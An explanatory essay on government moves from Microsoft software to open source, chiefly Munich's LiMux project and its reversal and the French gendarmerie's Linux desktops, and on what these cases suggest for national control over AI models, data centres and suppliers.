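# Government moves to open-source software and what they predict for sovereign AI

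## What governments tried to replace, and what a sovereign AI stack is

Since 2003, several governments have tried to move their offices from Microsoft's programs and other foreign software to open-source programs they control. Some, including the city of Munich, went back. Others have kept going for well over a decade, and a new wave of attempts began in 2025 and 2026. Governments are now trying something similar with artificial intelligence (AI) by training national models, investing in national companies, or running models in data centres under their own law. The aim in both fields is called digital sovereignty, a government's ability to run, change and replace the technology it depends on without a foreign supplier's consent.

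Users of two American AI models suddenly lost access in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, and the company saw no way to comply except to switch both models off for everyone. Its less powerful models kept running. The restrictions ended about three weeks later, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. A foreign ministry with a service built on Fable 5 would have had no say in imposing or lifting the restrictions.

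### The government desktop

A civil servant's computer depends on several layers of software. The operating system, Windows in most offices, starts the machine and gives other programs access to its screen, disk and network. Civil servants use an office suite (a word processor, a spreadsheet and a presentation program) and a mail and calendar program, which run on the operating system. On servers, a mail system stores and delivers messages, and a directory stores users' passwords and access rights, so that one login opens the right folders and printers. Specialist applications, which German officials call Fachverfahren, each handle one administrative task, such as vehicle registration or social benefits.

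The consultancy Strategy&, part of PwC, mapped such a system in a 2019 study of software dependence for Germany's interior ministry, *Strategische Marktanalyse zur Reduzierung von Abhängigkeiten von einzelnen Software-Anbietern*. It found Microsoft products in every layer of the federal administration's software. Of the authorities directly under the federal government, 96% used Microsoft Office and Windows, and 69% used Windows Server. The study lists specialist applications separately, because each ministry runs its own, and concentrates on office software and operating systems. That is reasonable for a market analysis, but it leaves out the layer where a ministry has the fewest substitutes.

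Strategy& also rated the harms of this dependence and considered information security the most serious. Officials could not inspect the code, the programs sent usage data to Microsoft's servers, and the company could in principle deactivate licences remotely. Strategy& rated uncontrollable costs a moderate problem, even though Microsoft had raised some licence prices by up to 30% in 2018. Companies seem to have different priorities. *Organizational Adoption of Open Source Software*, a 2012 study of large American firms by Spinellis and Giannikas, reviewed earlier research and found that purchase price and total cost were the main reasons for choosing open source. A government migration that saves no money may therefore still achieve what its sponsors wanted, provided they sought security or independence from the start and did not adopt those aims after the savings failed to appear.

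### How lock-in works

Lock-in means that leaving a supplier costs more than staying, even when a better or cheaper product exists. The switching cost is the total cost of the change, including conversion, retraining, testing and lost work. On a government desktop, these costs arise in several places.

File formats are the most visible. A word processor saves documents in a particular format, and a rival program may open the file but shift the page breaks or mangle a form. Fixing this becomes a project for an office that has twenty years of archived forms and exchanges them with courts and companies.

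Templates and macros are worse, because nobody has a list of them. A template is a prepared document, such as a form letter with the right letterhead. A macro is a small program inside a document or spreadsheet that fills in fields or calculates a fee. Clerks write their own macros over years in a language specific to the office suite, and another suite will run them badly or not at all. *Escaping Path Dependency*, Dobusch's study of Munich's decision to leave Windows, quotes a consultant who called them "hidden special purpose applications". The city's count of its macros, forms and templates rose from 7,000 in 2002 to 13,700 in 2006, as departments reported more of them.

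Specialist applications tie an office to the operating system they run on. Developers write for the system most customers have, and customers buy the system with the most applications. Economists call this an indirect network effect. Dobusch considers it much stronger on the desktop than the direct benefit of using the same system as other people, because common protocols and formats already let different systems exchange files. Software that an organisation writes itself can also tie it to a system. Spinellis and Giannikas give the example of a company that writes programs with Microsoft's .NET tools and then finds that they run reliably only on Windows.

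Habit also keeps offices on their existing software. Clerks know how to use it, and the technicians who maintain the machines have more to lose, because a new operating system devalues skills that took them years to acquire. In Munich, Dobusch found the loudest resistance among the IT staff of individual departments. He describes the whole process as a spiral in which each licence and training course makes the next purchase from the same supplier more sensible.

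Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, whom Dobusch quotes as the main dissenters from this view, hold that dominant products mostly dominate because they are good. Some evidence also suggests that lock-in is smaller than it looks. In *Lock-In and Unobserved Preferences in Server Operating System Adoption*, Hong and Rezende (2007) examined the choice between Windows and Linux, the best-known open-source operating system, at over 100,000 American establishments. Establishments tended to choose what they had used before, but the estimated lock-in shrank considerably once the study accounted for lasting differences in their preferences. The data cover servers, which a few specialists run, rather than the computers office staff work on, so I would not assume the result holds for desktops. It does mean that a government's staying with Microsoft is, on its own, weak evidence that the government is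 trapped.

### Open source, and the price of a free licence

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may use, study, change and pass on. Under the usual definition, as Spinellis and Giannikas summarise it, its licence also may not exclude particular people, groups or fields of use. Examples include Linux and LibreOffice, the office suite that most governments leaving Microsoft Office have turned to. An open document format, such as the OpenDocument format LibreOffice uses, is a way of storing files whose full specification is public, so any programmer can write software that reads and saves them. A government can adopt open formats while keeping a commercial office suite, which makes a later change of software cheaper. Kompetenzzentrum Öffentliche IT's *Strategische Beschaffung in der IT-Konsolidierung*, a German paper on public procurement, recommends open standards and modular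 software, alongside free software, as remedies for lock-in.

Open-source licences usually cost nothing, but the licence is only one part of the total cost of ownership, meaning all the costs of a system over its life. An administration that switches still has to convert documents, rewrite macros, adapt or replace specialist applications, train staff and pay for support. Until every application has been moved, it also pays for dual operation, in which the old and new systems run side by side with two sets of tools and skills. The economist Hal Varian and colleagues, whom Dobusch quotes, concluded that a switch from Windows to Linux could be very costly even if the new supplier waived its licence fees. But most switching costs are paid once, while a subscription is paid every year, so whether switching saves money depends heavily on how many years the comparison covers.

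Offices can lower the risk by changing the easy parts first. Strategy& collected more than 60 projects meant to reduce dependence on a software supplier, over 80% of them in the public sector. About 70% dealt with office software and only about 40% with the desktop operating system. The projects were slow. More than half had begun by 2014, and at least half were still under way in 2019. A decision to adopt a program is also a poor guide to whether people use it. Following earlier research, Spinellis and Giannikas distinguish management's decision to adopt a system from the later stage in which the organisation does or does not make it part of daily work.

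### The layers of a sovereign AI stack

AI also comes in layers, and a sovereign AI stack consists of the layers needed to run AI, to the extent that a state controls them. The bottom layer is the chips that do the calculations, which almost every state has to buy abroad. The chips sit in data centres, which provide power, cooling and networking. The model is the trained system, such as a language model that has learned from a vast body of text. Serving software loads the model onto the chips and divides their time among users. Applications are the tools officials use, such as a drafting assistant, a search tool for case files or a translation service.

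Other authors divide the stack differently. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a common five-layer version that starts with energy and leaves out serving software. *Sovereign AI* (2025) has four pillars: data, computing power, models and norms. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a joint report of the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, extend the stack from minerals to skilled people and government institutions. The longer the list, the fewer countries can hope to control all of it. Tanner and colleagues conclude that full control is infeasible for almost any country and recommend "managed interdependence" instead. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to both institutions and would welcome that conclusion, though the report includes a statement that donations did not influence it. Dale (2025) reaches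 a similar conclusion in an academic journal article, *Sovereign AI in 2025*, writing that on a strict reading China is arguably the only country with a full stack of its own.

*AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI, contrasts a hard definition of AI sovereignty, in which every component is domestic, with a soft one, in which the state keeps some strategic control over what it buys. The hard version is out of reach for most states, and the soft one can create a false sense of security because the supplier keeps its leverage. The institute proposes defining sovereignty as the capacity to choose one's dependencies and rearrange them when necessary. This is close to the test for software above, and a ministry can check it by asking whether it could change its model or data centre next year.

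### Three routes

A state that wants more control over AI can train a model itself, usually through universities and public supercomputers. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 organisations with European Union funding, is building models for the Union's languages. A state can also back a national company with capital, contracts or computing power, as France has done with Mistral AI, or host a model that someone else made. Sovereign hosting means running any model, whoever made it, in data centres under the state's own law and control. Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) describes a similar choice between buying, building and leasing.

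Each route gives a government a different kind of control. A state that trains its own model knows what went into it and has people who can make another, but the model may lag well behind frontier models, the most capable available at the time. A national company's model may come closer, but the government then depends on that company's owners and finances. Hosting a foreign model can give officials a strong one soon, but they then rely on a foreign developer for the next one. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that no state can maximise domestic control, access to the frontier and a coherent policy all at once. In practice governments mix the routes. According to CSET, India supports its own language models while much of its AI work runs on American clouds and chips.

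Hosting also depends on what the developer releases. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download and run, often without the training data or code. A fully open-source model also comes with the training data and code, so that others can study how it was made and, with enough money, rebuild it. In public debate, people call both kinds "open". Wladawsky-Berger (2025), in *The Essential Role of Open Source in Sovereign AI*, reports a Linux Foundation survey of 233 respondents in which 84% thought access to weights very important for sovereign AI and 76% thought the same of transparency about training.

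Having a model's weights gives a ministry most of what it needs in practice. It can keep running a downloaded model after the developer or the developer's government decides to withdraw access, which nobody could do with Fable 5 in June 2026. It can usually also adapt the model with further training. But it can't check what the model was trained on, and some open-weight licences restrict who may use the model or for what, which the definition of open-source software doesn't allow.

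### Four questions for every case

Comparing a city that changed its word processor with a state that trained a language model requires asking the same questions about both.

- **Cost.** What did the project cost over its life, including conversion, training and dual operation, and who did the counting?
- **Dependence.** Which supplier did the government get free of, and which new one did it take on? A city that leaves Microsoft may come to lean on a small support firm or on a handful of its own programmers.
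- **Staff.** Did clerks and technicians use the new system, work around it, or push for a return?
- **Durability.** Did the project survive a change of government, a budget renewal and a new generation of technology?

Durability has three parts because projects can fail at each for different reasons. A new mayor may dislike a project the previous one began. A finance committee may refuse further money for upkeep that produces nothing visible. New technology, such as the move from installed programs to cloud services, can make a sound replacement look dated. AI projects will face this last test much earlier, because AI models are replaced within months while operating systems last for years. The clearest sign of failure is a reversal, meaning a formal decision to return to the old supplier. A project can also fade without a council vote, as offices gradually go back to the old programs.

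### What a few cases can predict

A past case supports a forecast when it reveals a mechanism that will also operate in the new case. If a migration stalled because nobody had counted the macros, a ministry whose staff are building hundreds of small automations around one AI model should expect similar trouble when it changes models. When two administrations replaced the same software and only one kept the replacement, comparing them also helps narrow down the possible causes.

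The evidence from software migrations isn't enough to estimate the odds that a sovereign AI project will, for instance, last ten years. Dobusch studied one city and claims only what the methodologist Robert Yin calls analytical generalisation, which refines a theory but doesn't give probabilities. Spinellis and Giannikas searched the literature for accounts of open-source adoption, found few with enough detail, and thought it imprudent to draw reliable conclusions from them as a group.

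The cases people know are also a skewed sample. Dobusch gathered 102 articles about Munich from five German news outlets, published between 2001 and 2007, and by 2007 the first Linux desktops had barely arrived. An administration that quietly changes its office suite and keeps the new one gets far less coverage, so a list drawn from memory will include too many launches and dramatic failures.

Some of the figures come from people and organisations with a stake in them. Microsoft and the firms that sell Linux support both gain or lose by what a migration appears to cost. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, describe the chipmaker Nvidia as a main driver and beneficiary of the phrase "AI sovereignty", and put its revenue from such projects at roughly $30 billion, or 14% of its total revenue. Wladawsky-Berger reports a survey in which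 nine in ten organisations called open source essential to sovereign AI, but it came from a foundation whose business is open source. These interests don't make the figures false, but a saving announced by the politician who ordered the migration, or a loss calculated by the company that stands to win the customer back, is weak evidence unless an auditor or a budget document supports it.

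## Munich: Linux on the city's desks, and the return to Windows

Supporters and opponents of government Linux both cite Munich more than any other city, and much of what they claim can be checked against the council's papers. Between 2006 and 2013 the city moved most of its office computers from Windows to LiMux, a version of Linux its own staff put together. In 2017 the council voted to return to Windows, and by 2023 Microsoft Office had also replaced the open-source office suite.

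### Leaving Windows

In the early 2000s Microsoft announced that it would stop supporting Windows NT 4.0, the system on Munich's computers. Without support the system would get no more security fixes, so the city had to replace it, and the easy option was to buy the next version of Windows. Christian Ude, the Social Democratic mayor, resented having no say in the matter. He later recalled that Microsoft had in effect told a customer with a five-figure number of computers to take it or leave it. His case for Linux rested partly on money, but from the start he also wanted to improve data security and make the city less reliant on one supplier.

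According to Ude, Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, interrupted a skiing holiday in Switzerland to offer the city a discount in person. Langner (2026), in *München auf Mastodon*, a post on a German Linux blog, reports that Ballmer cut the price from 36.6 to 23.7 million dollars. The city's credible threat to leave thus brought the price down by about a third, but the council still voted for Linux in 2003.

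In his 2024 talk *Late Lessons Learned LiMux*, Robert Jähne, the project's release manager until 2012, dates the real start of work on the desks to 2006. The city declared its target met in 2012 and closed the project in 2013, ten years after the vote.

### What the city built

LiMux was the city's own edition of Ubuntu, a free version of Linux. The team adapted it to Munich's networks, printers and security rules, and added the Firefox browser, the Thunderbird mail program and the office suite OpenOffice, which LibreOffice later replaced. Jähne lists about 40 people on the project, 24 of them city staff and 16 from outside. The two largest groups maintained the operating system and the office suite. With every new Ubuntu release, they had to carry over the city's changes and test the result.

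Earlier counts had put the number of templates and macros at 13,700 in 2006, but there turned out to be more than 21,000. The team replaced them with a smaller, checked collection in the OpenDocument format and with web forms. It also relied on WollMux, the city's own add-on for letterheads and forms. Jähne summarizes this work by saying that an administration moving to another office suite is really moving most of its working procedures. A clerk might copy last year's letter, pull figures from a spreadsheet that only its author understood, and retype data from a small database into a web application. Nobody had written these procedures down, and the move could break any of them.

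Many specialist applications ran only on Windows. The city moved some of them into the browser, where the operating system hardly matters, and ran others on central servers that sent only the display to clerks' Linux computers. Where neither worked, the clerk kept a Windows computer. From about 2014, the city also offered Microsoft Office through the central servers for outside documents that LibreOffice could not handle properly.

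The move to open-source mail and calendars went worse. The city awarded a contract for the system in December 2013 and introduced the mail server in the first half of 2016. *LiMux-Ausstieg durch die Hintertür?* (Reiter, 2017), a reply by Ude's successor Dieter Reiter to two Green councillors, says that the developer could not supply the missing functions and corrections before the end of 2018. The city would have had to wait until mid-2019 to use the system, and until then keep an old calendar that no vendor still supported. The return to Microsoft began with the mail system in December 2016, two months before the council voted on the desktop, when the project's steering group decided to let the maintenance contracts lapse. Early in 2017 the city moved its mail servers to Microsoft Exchange.

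### How many computers moved

The extent of Munich's move to Linux depends on which computers are counted. The project covered about 15,000 workplaces. About four fifths of them ran LiMux by 2012, and Langner gives about 14,800 LiMux machines for the end of 2013. But for 2017, the administration reported about 18,500 LiMux computers and 10,700 Windows computers to the council in Stadt München's *Ausplanung des IT-Gutachtens zur Neuorganisation der städtischen Informations- und Telekommunikationstechnik* (2017), the planning paper for the return to Windows.

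These figures are compatible. The project measured progress against its own list, while the planning paper contains an inventory of the whole city four years later. Some of the 3,700 additional LiMux machines were probably new, and others may have been outside the project's scope. The inventory is more useful for judging the result. It shows Linux on 63% of the city's computers, and Thomas Bönig, who took over the city's IT in 2018, gave a range of 65 to 75%. More than 10,000 machines either never left Windows or went back to it, so Munich had to maintain a complete Windows operation throughout.

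### What staff thought of it

The city took part in Great Place to Work, a general survey of working conditions, in 2013, and surveyed all employees about IT alone in 2015. Stadt München reports that most employees were dissatisfied with the city's IT, and that a main reason was problems they attributed to LiMux and OpenOffice.

Staff complained that files were slow to open and save, that printing was slow and unreliable, and that templates and forms crashed. They said documents from outside lost their formatting, sometimes so badly that nobody could use them, and spreadsheets were regularly damaged when saved in the other suite's format. Bönig added that some employees thought LiMux was bad for their careers because other employers ask for experience with Microsoft Office, a complaint that technical repairs could not have resolved.

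It is harder to say how much of this was the fault of open source. The city used an old version of LibreOffice because specialist applications depended on it, and newer releases had already corrected some of the faults staff complained about. Staff were also judging printers, networks and support. The Document Foundation, which develops LibreOffice and had an interest in defending it, replied in February 2017 that 15% of users had reported serious problems with Microsoft Office too, according to Somos Libres' *Declaración de The Document Foundation sobre ciudad de Munich*. Still, the discontent was real and older than the politics of the return, since the first survey took place in 2013, before Reiter became mayor.

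### The review and the two votes

Reiter, a Social Democrat like Ude, took office in May 2014. That November two Green councillors, Florian Roth and Dominik Krause, asked for a staff survey as the basis for an outside review of the city's IT. The council ordered the review in March 2015, and the consultancy Accenture delivered the final version in August 2016. The review dealt mainly with how the city organised its IT. The interim report, *Externe Untersuchung der IT der Landeshauptstadt München (LHM)* (2016), starts with departments, committees and procedures.

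Accenture's review did not recommend a full return to Windows, though people often describe it as the expert advice that sent Munich back. As Stadt München quotes it, the review made one recommendation on LiMux, which was to keep stabilising and improving it. The consultants expected LiMux to remain widespread in the city for years, and they wanted new versions to reach staff faster and more applications to run in the browser. Separately, they proposed that the city build a capable Windows client, meaning a standard, centrally managed Windows setup for office computers. The Document Foundation likewise reported that Accenture wanted both systems in a basic configuration, with the applications separated from the operating system.

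Councillors of the two governing parties, the Social Democrats (SPD) and the conservative CSU, proposed the full return to Windows. In their amendment, which appears in Stadt München's *Ergebnis der externen Begutachtung der IT der LHM* (2017), they told the administration to plan a single Windows-based client for the whole city by the end of 2020, with "market-standard" products for word processing, spreadsheets, mail and browsing. Until then, each department could choose between the new Windows client and a mixture.

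On 15 February 2017 the full council formally ordered a plan for the return to Windows. A sentence added to the text before the vote reserved the final decision until councillors had seen a rough cost estimate. Opponents still had nine months to argue against the return, including through a petition in March. On 23 November 2017 the council approved the plan for the Windows client and postponed the decision on Microsoft Office.

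Accenture accepted the change and, in a supplement to its review, called standardisation and independence from any one operating system the right goals. But the administration listed the costs of the new Windows workplaces separately, openly explaining that the task went well beyond what Accenture had asked for in the review.

### What it cost

No independent party ever calculated the lifetime cost of LiMux. The available figures come from the city administration, Microsoft's side and the consultants who planned the return to Windows, and they measure different things.

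| What the figure compares or covers | Million euros | Who made it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiMux project against the same change with Microsoft products | 23 against 34 | City administration, 2012 | Upkeep after 2012, including the years of running Linux and Windows together |
| LiMux against Windows XP with Office 2003 | 61 against 17 | Hewlett-Packard for Microsoft, 2013 | The cost of replacing Windows XP, which lost support in 2014 |
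| New Windows workplaces, over six years | 49 | Reiter, 2017 | Microsoft Office for all but 6,000 users |
| All the IT projects of the 2017 plan, over six years | 86 | Reiter, 2017 | The same; 37 million of it is for projects other than the Windows workplace |
| Moving everyone to Microsoft Office | 20 once, and 3 more in operation to 2023 | KPMG for the city, 2018 | Any comparison with using LibreOffice alone |

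The people who ran the project also calculated the city's saving of 11 million euros, and the 34 million is an estimate of costs the city never incurred. Microsoft's figure is weaker because its study assumed that Munich could have kept using software from 2001 and 2003, which no administration could have done for long. Microsoft also did not publish the study in full. Neither figure helps much in estimating the cost of keeping LiMux going, which was the question that mattered in 2017.

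Estimates for the return ran from about 50 to about 100 million euros, mainly because people included different costs. The Document Foundation warned in February 2017 of nearly 90 million. When the Green councillors put the same figure to Reiter, he would not confirm it for the move to Windows. He gave 86 million for the whole programme and 49 million for the Windows workplaces, which covered licences, hardware, training, adapted applications, the rollout and 6,000 copies of Microsoft Office. Separating the two was fair, since the city would have had to pay for much of the rest with any operating system. But it also made the return look cheaper than it was, because the city had not yet priced Microsoft Office for everyone else.

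Stadt München's *Umstieg von LibreOffice auf Microsoft Office* (2018) gives the missing figure for the change of office suite. The auditing firm KPMG calculated that the change would leave the city about 20 million euros worse off in one-time costs and 2.7 million in operation between 2019 and 2023. Another 10 million was to go toward turning paper-based forms into digital procedures. Adding the 49 million for the Windows workplaces brings the return to between 72 and 82 million euros, depending on whether KPMG's 20 million already includes the 10 million. The sum is rough, because KPMG used discounted values and Reiter used plain spending, but it is a better estimate than the 49 million alone. It is about three times what the city says it spent on moving to Linux.

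KPMG compared the cost of switching to Microsoft Office with the cost of keeping both Microsoft Office and LibreOffice, the city's existing and expensive arrangement. It did not examine LibreOffice alone, because the city considered that option unrealistic. Even compared with keeping both suites, Microsoft Office did not pay for itself by 2023, but KPMG still recommended it. The administration based its case on benefits that are hard to price, such as a smoother connection to its electronic filing system.

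In April 2017 the CSU, one of the parties behind the return to Windows, asked for an independent auditor to compare the total cost of ownership of Windows and LiMux before the November vote. The comparison was to include the city staff who developed LiMux and the extra cost of adapting specialist applications. According to Stadt München's *Kostenschätzung städtisches IT-Betriebssystem* (2017), the administration supported the idea but said an auditor could start only after the city had planned the Windows client in detail. The council therefore chose the operating system before anyone had made the comparison.

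### Specialist applications and dual operation

Bönig attributes the reversal to technical problems. He said that more and more suppliers of Munich's roughly 850 specialist applications had withdrawn their Linux versions, and that some hardware no longer worked with LiMux because nobody had written drivers, the programs that connect a device to the operating system. When the health and environment department wanted a new environmental information system, it could not find a supplier whose standard product connected to LibreOffice, so the city had to pay for an adaptation and pay again with each update.

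Windows therefore had to stay alongside Linux. Technicians had to package, test and distribute each new program or security fix separately for the two systems, and again for the old versions of Windows that some computers needed to run old applications. The work piled up, and a new version of the desktop took up to two and a half years to reach everyone. Meanwhile, staff used programs with bugs that the developers had fixed long before, and they blamed LiMux.

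The office suites had the same problem. LibreOffice was on about 30,000 computers, but by 2018 about 3,000 Microsoft Office licences were also in use, and another 6,000 had been approved. Each department that got Microsoft Office could exchange files more easily with outsiders but less easily with neighbouring departments, which then had a reason to ask for it too. Stadt München expected this and used it as an argument for completing the change.

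In a short 2019 analysis, consultants at PwC similarly judged LiMux uneconomic overall because of the development work and because only Munich used it. The city had altered Ubuntu so heavily that it gained little from other users' work and needed more than ten developers of its own. Jähne's figures support this, with 13 city employees working on the operating system and the office suite. PwC contrasted Munich with the French gendarmerie, which changed Ubuntu only slightly and needed just two developers. If PwC is right, much of Munich's burden came from its choice to build its own system, and moving to a lightly modified Ubuntu might have cost far less.

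Other evidence also weakens the technical explanation. The reviewers allowed 8,500 working days to get the 850 applications ready for the new Windows client, or ten days each. They thought this was enough because the city had already made many of its applications independent of the operating system when it moved to Linux. That independence would also have made it easier to stay with Linux. The city was also a long way from having a single Windows version. In 2016 the building department still had about 1,500 users whose specialist applications ran on Windows 2000 and Windows XP, according to Stadt München. They were still on obsolete systems because nobody had replaced those applications, not because of LiMux.

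Bönig also had a stake in the decision, since he arrived after the vote and his job was to carry it out. His broader point, that no city could by itself persuade the makers of specialist applications to support its operating system, is harder to dismiss. He said that Munich's partners had all dropped out of the joint project over the years. He wanted the federal government to certify two or three operating systems for public offices and require every supplier to support them.

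### An IT service in the middle of a reorganisation

Judith Greif, a Green politician in Munich, blames the way the city managed its IT. During the migration to LiMux, the city was also taking control of IT away from its departments, a reorganisation it had decided on in 2007 and put into effect in January 2012. Greif said that some departments resented the loss of control and responded by disparaging the new software and obstructing it, which drove up the cost. She added that support was understaffed and much of the hardware was old.

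The city's own papers support much of this. Jähne describes an administration with more than 20 largely independent organisations, over 50 sites and about 1,000 IT workers, in which every department had its own IT unit. The project's support team had five people. At the start of 2012, about 80% of the city's servers and network equipment was past its accounting life. By 2017 the city had spent or committed about 80 million euros on renewing it. Accenture found five separate systems for managing users' accounts and rights, long-vacant IT jobs, and new applications that took three to five years from the first request to daily use. Departments had built their own workarounds to the official service, which created new security risks.

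Old equipment and late updates can cause slow printing and delays in saving files on any operating system. The city wrote in a heading of its planning paper that neither the Windows nor the LiMux computers met the departments' needs. If staff disliked both, changing the operating system was unlikely to be enough. The administration also warned councillors that the return to Windows would not be quick or simple and that service might get worse for a while.

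But an efficient IT department would still have received Word documents from the state government, companies and citizens, and LibreOffice would still have shifted some of their page breaks. The department also couldn't have made suppliers write software for Linux. Greif had a political motive to blame the organisation, because her party had defended LiMux. Bad management does explain why the faults lasted so long and why staff stopped expecting anyone to fix them.

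Jähne saw the organisation from inside, and his conclusions combine the two accounts. He warns administrations that they will still need the money they used to spend on licences, to pay for developers and outside support. This is awkward in a public budget because open source needs fewer licences but more staff, and finance officers renew licences without much thought but dislike new posts. Tenders that require a security certificate or 100 million euros in annual revenue cause similar trouble, because they exclude most of the medium-sized firms that support open-source products.

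Jähne estimates that about a third of staff welcome a change, a third wait and see, and a third refuse. He thinks the effort should go into the middle group, while the leadership states clearly that the decision stands. He also says users accept it when Microsoft tells them something is impossible, but not when their own IT department does. Jähne left the city for a private IT firm in 2012 and says he is not promoting any open-source product. He still regards open source as a strategic choice, citing independence, control over software and data protection, but not savings.

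### Reiter, Microsoft and the council majority

The political explanation starts with the mayor, Reiter, who had a reputation as a Microsoft fan when he took office and distanced himself from LiMux at once. As head of the city's economic affairs department, he had helped bring Microsoft's German headquarters to Munich, Langner recalls. Reiter's party then joined the CSU in demanding more than the reviewers had recommended, and the council decided before the cost comparison that the CSU itself had requested. *Talk more politics* (Bovenizer, 2026), a report on a speech by the city's present IT chief, Laura Dornheim, also describes the 2017 decision as politically driven. *München si vsakih nekaj let premisli* (2026), an article in the Slovenian computer magazine *Monitor*, adds lobbying by Microsoft to the explanation.

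The dates fit this story only in part. Reiter's work on the headquarters came before May 2014, and Microsoft moved into the new building in 2016, several months before the first vote, so the city had nothing left to gain from choosing Windows in 2017. An earlier promise is possible, but no document shows one. Staff had complained about LiMux in 2013, under Ude, and the Greens, who later opposed the return, requested the survey and outside review. The city also dropped its open-source mail system because the supplier could not deliver. That account comes from Reiter, who had an interest in it, but the dates he gives are precise and the Greens could have checked them.

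The critics also suspected the reviewers. In November 2016, members of a Free Software Foundation Europe mailing list pointed out that Accenture had worked with Microsoft since at least 2014, and one of them, Wolfgang (2016), asked how anyone could take such a review seriously. The connection is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't explain the vote well, because Accenture had advised the city to keep improving LiMux and the councillors went further than that advice.

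Bönig called the return a purely factual decision and said he had never noticed any influence by the mayor. He joined the city in 2018, so he could not have observed the decision. Dornheim was not in charge at the time of the decision either, and she speaks for a city hall that now favours open source.

Politics best explains the extent and timing of the reversal. Using Linux and Windows side by side had made the computers slow to update and costly to run, and a disorganised IT service had let the faults last until most staff were unhappy. These problems were reason enough for some change, whatever the politics, but the council could either repair the mixed system, as Accenture proposed, or move to a single operating system. Moving entirely to Linux was hardly possible while suppliers wrote for Windows, so the council majority chose Windows. A mayor with Ude's convictions would probably have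 taken Accenture's advice.

### The return, and what came after

The return to Windows took nearly as long as the move to Linux. The administration expected to have the new Windows client ready by the end of 2020 and to need at least two more years to install it on every desk. In the meantime it had to build a new version of LiMux, because the Ubuntu release underneath would lose support in April 2019. The city planned LiMux 6.0 for 2018, with support until March 2023. Munich was therefore paying for both desktops for several years.

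Templates also became a problem again. In 2017 the city believed it had about 12,000 forms and templates and more than 300 macros. A year later, KPMG's team searched staff folders with software and found more than 100,000 forms and templates. The figures aren't comparable, because the search also picked up versions and copies that a manual list would omit. Still, for the second time in fifteen years, Munich had underestimated how many of these files its clerks had made, and this time the files tied the city to LibreOffice. Open formats did not prevent this, because the forms and macros still depended on the software that ran them.

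In 2018 all the departments supported the change to Microsoft Office, although some doubted that the budget would cover converting forms and macros. After the 2020 election the Greens and the SPD formed a coalition, still under Reiter, and agreed to prefer open source wherever it was technically and financially feasible. The city nevertheless continued moving its clerks to Microsoft Office and finished in 2023.

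The newer policy does not cover the desktop. Since 2024 an open-source office in the administration has looked after software that the city writes and publishes. According to Bovenizer, Dornheim told a conference in October 2026 that the city's tender rules make open source the default "whenever possible" and that Munich is replacing products from VMware, Oracle and Atlassian. The city is replacing VMware's software, which lets one physical server do the work of several, with an open-source product called Proxmox. According to Monitor, this change will be complete in 2027 and save a million euros a year. PostgreSQL will be the city's database, and OpenProject and XWiki will replace Atlassian's programs for planning tasks and sharing documentation.

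These are mostly programs for IT staff and project teams. Few clerks will notice which software divides up a server, and replacing it doesn't involve converting 100,000 letter templates. The city therefore avoids most of what made LiMux hard, but it remains as reliant on Microsoft as before because the software clerks use stays the same.

In March 2026 Reiter lost the run-off election to Dominik Krause, the Green councillor who had asked for the staff survey in 2014. *Open-Source in der Verwaltung* (Grüne München Hadern, 2026), published by a local branch of Krause's party, presents the new policy as another step towards digital sovereignty. In December 2026 Krause opened an account on the city's own server for Mastodon, an open-source social network, and used it to announce a parking app whose code the city has published. Langner reports that the city has no plan to bring back the Linux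 desktop, although Monitor writes of a coming return to Linux.

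## The French gendarmerie and France's 2026 plan for the ministries

The French gendarmerie is a branch of the armed forces that polices the countryside and small towns. It chose Linux for its office computers in 2007, soon after Munich began installing LiMux, and has not switched back. The latest official count comes from General Marc Boget, who runs the IT agency of the gendarmerie and the national police and gave sworn testimony to a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026. He said that 1,054 of the gendarmerie's 80,000 workstations still ran Windows, all for narrow specialist needs, and that none of its servers did (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 39*, 2026).

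That leaves about 78,900 computers on Linux, or nearly 99%. Tech Newsday's *France orders full shift from Windows to Linux across government workstations* (2026) gives a figure of more than 100,000, while Boero's *Ils vivent sans Microsoft depuis 20 ans, eux* (2026) gives 72,000, which was the force's target in 2013. Boget's count is the most reliable, since he is responsible for the machines and was under oath.

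### From the office suite to the operating system

Gendarmes work in thousands of small stations. Dumond (2013), in *Linux on desktop*, counted 95,000 users on some 4,300 local networks. The average network had ten users, and most had a line of only 1 Mbit/s to the central data centre. Until 2004 about 20,000 people could use the force's private network. The force then had to give everyone mail, a calendar and internet access while spending as little new money as possible. Stéphane Dumond, who ran the Linux project from 2008 to 2015, told Lecrivain, Hicks and colleagues (2022), for *Poste de travail Linux*, a study for the French tax administration, that Windows servers on that scale would have meant a large bill at every version change.

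The first step changed little on users' computers. Between 2002 and 2004 the IT department moved its applications onto the internal network, according to Interoperable Europe's *Towards the freedom of the operating system*, an EU case study based on interviews. Increasingly these were web applications, which run on a central server and need only a browser on the user's computer. In *Sécurité informatique, Open-source et technologies intranet* (2016), an account of his years in the department, Colonel Guimard calls the rule behind this the "brick model". Every project had to use open protocols and stay separable from the others, so that the force could replace one supplier without disrupting the rest.

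By Guimard's account, Microsoft prompted the next step in 2004 by changing the way it sold Office, which added €120 to the cost of each computer. On a fixed budget that meant fewer computers, and their number was one of the figures on the minister's dashboard. The colonel in charge of the budget brought the problem to Guimard's team, who mentioned OpenOffice without much conviction. He tried it for a few days, found he could manage, and backed it. The director general then went further than the team had expected and ordered OpenOffice onto every computer in the force, including those at headquarters.

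Guimard says 70,000 gendarmerie workstations had OpenOffice in 2005. Dumond dates the change to 2004 and says 90,000 copies of OpenOffice replaced 20,000 of Microsoft Office, so many computers apparently got an office suite for the first time.

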